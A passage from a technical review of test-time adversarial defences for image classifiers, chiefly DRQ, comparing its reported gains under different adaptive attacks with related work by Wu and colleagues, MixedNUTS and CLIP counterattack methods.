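| CIFAR-100, L∞ training (Rice) | 19.01% | 24.19% | 17.79% |

The paper's text reports an improvement of up to 5.15 points, which is the gain for the Wong network, but the largest gain in its results is 8.39 points, for the Rice network on CIFAR-10. The L2 version lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

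The attacks used to measure robustness make a large difference to the apparent gain, as the results for the Wong network show.

| Attack | Ordinary | DRQ, L∞ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest change | 44.35% | 71.43% | 27.1 points |
| Square Attack | 51.22% | 72.28% | 21.1 points |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 45.83% | 58.97% | 13.1 points |
| Adaptive, averaged over random noise | 46.77% | 52.62% | 5.9 points |
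| Adaptive, averaged over short attacks | 53.59% | 53.73% | 0.1 points |

The two adaptive attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step. This steers them towards wrong labels that persist when the image is altered further, which are the labels DRQ tends to select. Without these attacks, DRQ would have appeared several times as effective.

Running the attacks for four times as many steps lowered accuracy only from 48.52% to 47.93%. Schwinn and colleagues also attacked the whole DRQ procedure at once, but the gradients vanished or exploded along the long chain of calculations. No one appears to have published an independent attack on DRQ, and the study by Croce and colleagues does not include it. The true gain could therefore be smaller than reported.

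DRQ is also slow. Accuracy levelled off at about 20 exploration steps and 20 quantification steps per class, so a single prediction with ten classes takes 400 gradient steps, plus any calibration. For ImageNet, Schwinn and colleagues searched only the ten classes with the largest logits. This shortcut is unsafe under attack because an attacker could push the correct class out of the top ten, but searching all 1,000 classes required too much compute to test.

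Both searches seem necessary. Replacing either with random noise removed the gain for the Wong network on corrupted and attacked images.

### When the correct class is the more stable one

DRQ assumes that the correct class is more stable around an image than the other classes. If a wrong class is more stable, DRQ keeps a wrong prediction or even introduces one.

Adversarial training gives some reason to expect the assumption to hold, as Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, prove. Suppose that somewhere within the training budget around an image, a wrong class has a probability of at least p. The correct class then has at most 1 − p at that point, so the cross-entropy there is at least −ln(1 − p). If the average worst-case loss is ρ, the share of images with such a point nearby is at most

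ρ / (−ln(1 − p)).

With ρ = 0.5, at most 72% of images can have a nearby point where the classifier gives a wrong class a probability of at least 50%. The limit falls to 22% of images for a probability of at least 90%, and to 11% for at least 99%. Even imperfect adversarial training therefore limits mistakes more tightly the more confident they are. AugMix lowers the loss on random blends, but doing so puts no comparable limit on the worst-case loss.

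Wu and colleagues searched within an L∞ distance of 0.030 of each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images for wrong predictions with at least 90% confidence. They found such predictions for 26 of the images with an adversarially trained network and for 277 with an ordinary one.

Confidence was useful for rejecting attacked images when the network was adversarially trained and the attack budget was small. With a budget of 0.010, attacks succeeded on 11% of the images that this network had classified correctly. Rejecting every prediction below 90% confidence reduced this to 2.2% and kept 86.7% of the unattacked images. For the ordinary network, the same rule reduced successful attacks only from 99.3% to 99.1%. The rule also helped the adversarially trained network less as the budget grew, reducing successful attacks from 34.7% to 29.7% at 0.030.

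Wu and colleagues then used confidence to correct labels. Their search looks within a radius ξ of x for the input z that maximises

f(z) − λ‖z − x‖,

and predicts its label. The second term favours nearby inputs, but their experiments set λ to 0 and looked only for the highest confidence. They made 9,000 attacked images, one for each wrong class of 1,000 test images.

| Attack budget and search radius | Wrong before the search | Corrected | Newly wrong | Wrong after the search |
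|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 352 | 94 | 27 | 285 |
| 0.015 | 469 | 114 | 20 | 375 |

The search removed about a fifth of the errors. Its theory applies only if the attack budget and the search radius add up to no more than the training budget. For a network trained at 0.030, this means that if the two are equal, each can be at most 0.015. DRQ far exceeds this limit, since an attacker can move the image by 8/255 and DRQ then searches another 16/255, so the image may end up 24/255 from the original, three times the training budget. Only experiments support DRQ's gains at that distance.

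Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, found a similar difference in newer networks. In a range of adversarially trained networks, the gap between the two largest probabilities was typically larger for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Even correct predictions on attacked images tended to have a larger gap than wrong predictions on clean images. Their ordinary CIFAR-100 network, however, was more confident in its mistakes under attack than in its correct predictions on clean images.

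They used this difference to combine an accurate ordinary network with a robust one, without searching around the image:

p_mix = (1 − a) · p_ordinary + a · p_robust.

The ordinary network first puts all its probability on its chosen class. When the networks disagree, the combined prediction follows the robust network only if that network gives its own class a lead of more than (1 − a)/a over the ordinary network's class. With a = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. A correct lead of 0.40 on an attacked image is therefore enough to change the prediction, but a mistaken lead of 0.10 on a clean image is not.

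Bai and colleagues also transform the robust network's logits to widen the difference between large and small leads. Compared with the robust network alone, the combination raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.22% to 83.08% and lowered accuracy under adaptive attack from 42.67% to 41.80%.

They did not test networks trained with AugMix. These networks probably resemble ordinary ones under attack, because for every image Schwinn and colleagues' attacks found a wrong label that DRQ preferred. Stability under mild random changes is no substitute, since Kalita and Singh found it nearly useless for separating right from wrong high-confidence predictions.

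### Confidence and the search radius

DRQ's calibration uses the image's own confidence as its threshold, so higher confidence on clean images might let it search further. In a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, Schwinn and colleagues found that the average radius stayed about the same for thresholds up to 0.5 and rose rapidly above 0.9. But they varied the threshold within one network and did not test whether training that raises confidence also widens the radius.

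A linear classifier with two classes suggests that higher confidence alone would not increase the search radius, which is the distance from an image to the nearest equally confident input of the other class. If the image lies at distance D from the boundary, that input lies D beyond it, so the radius is 2D. Doubling the logits raises the confidence of both inputs equally, so the radius stays at 2D and would grow only if the boundary moved farther from the image.

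DRQ also never changes a label in this classifier. Exploration finds the best example of the predicted class 3D from the boundary, so every point in a ball of radius D around it is at least 2D from the boundary. The best example of the rival class is only D beyond the boundary, so the ball around it touches the boundary, where the rival's probability is 50%. DRQ can correct mistakes only where the boundary bends or forms islands.

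In a real network, a wider search might reach the correct class beyond such an island, but it might also reach more stable regions of other wrong classes. Confident mistakes would also get a wide search radius. For AugMix, the question may matter little in practice, because the calibration results suggest AugMix hardly changes average confidence on clean images.

### Later searches and their tests

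Later test-time defences also change the input before classifying it. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) relies on the network's own predicted labels, as the method of Alfarra and colleagues does, so the paper follows the advice of Croce and colleagues and includes attacks aimed at that weakness. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) instead tries to make adaptive attacks take longer to compute, which does not rule out a successful attack.

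Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, with the embeddings of written class names. The counterattack in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) looks for the change δ, within a budget such as 4/255, that maximises

‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖₂,

where e(x) is the image's embedding. It moves an attacked image away from its current representation without first choosing a class, so the label can change. Nothing in this objective favours the correct class, however. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that under strong attacks the counterattack can move the image towards the wrong class name, and that its results vary when the image is flipped or slightly noisy.

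Researchers were still developing such counterattacks in June 2026, when *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) proposed guiding them with several views of the image. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a standard protocol in which researchers attack CLIP without any defence, then apply the defence to the resulting images. This test is lenient because it measures robustness only to attackers who do not know about the defence.

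A defence can raise accuracy against attacks that ignore it but lower accuracy against attacks designed to account for it. Croce and colleagues tested a defence that adjusts each image until a second network no longer classifies it as attacked. Without the defence, the CIFAR-10 network had 49.3% accuracy under attack. With it, accuracy was 56.0% on images made to fool the undefended network, but only 43.8% when the attack was designed to account for the defence.
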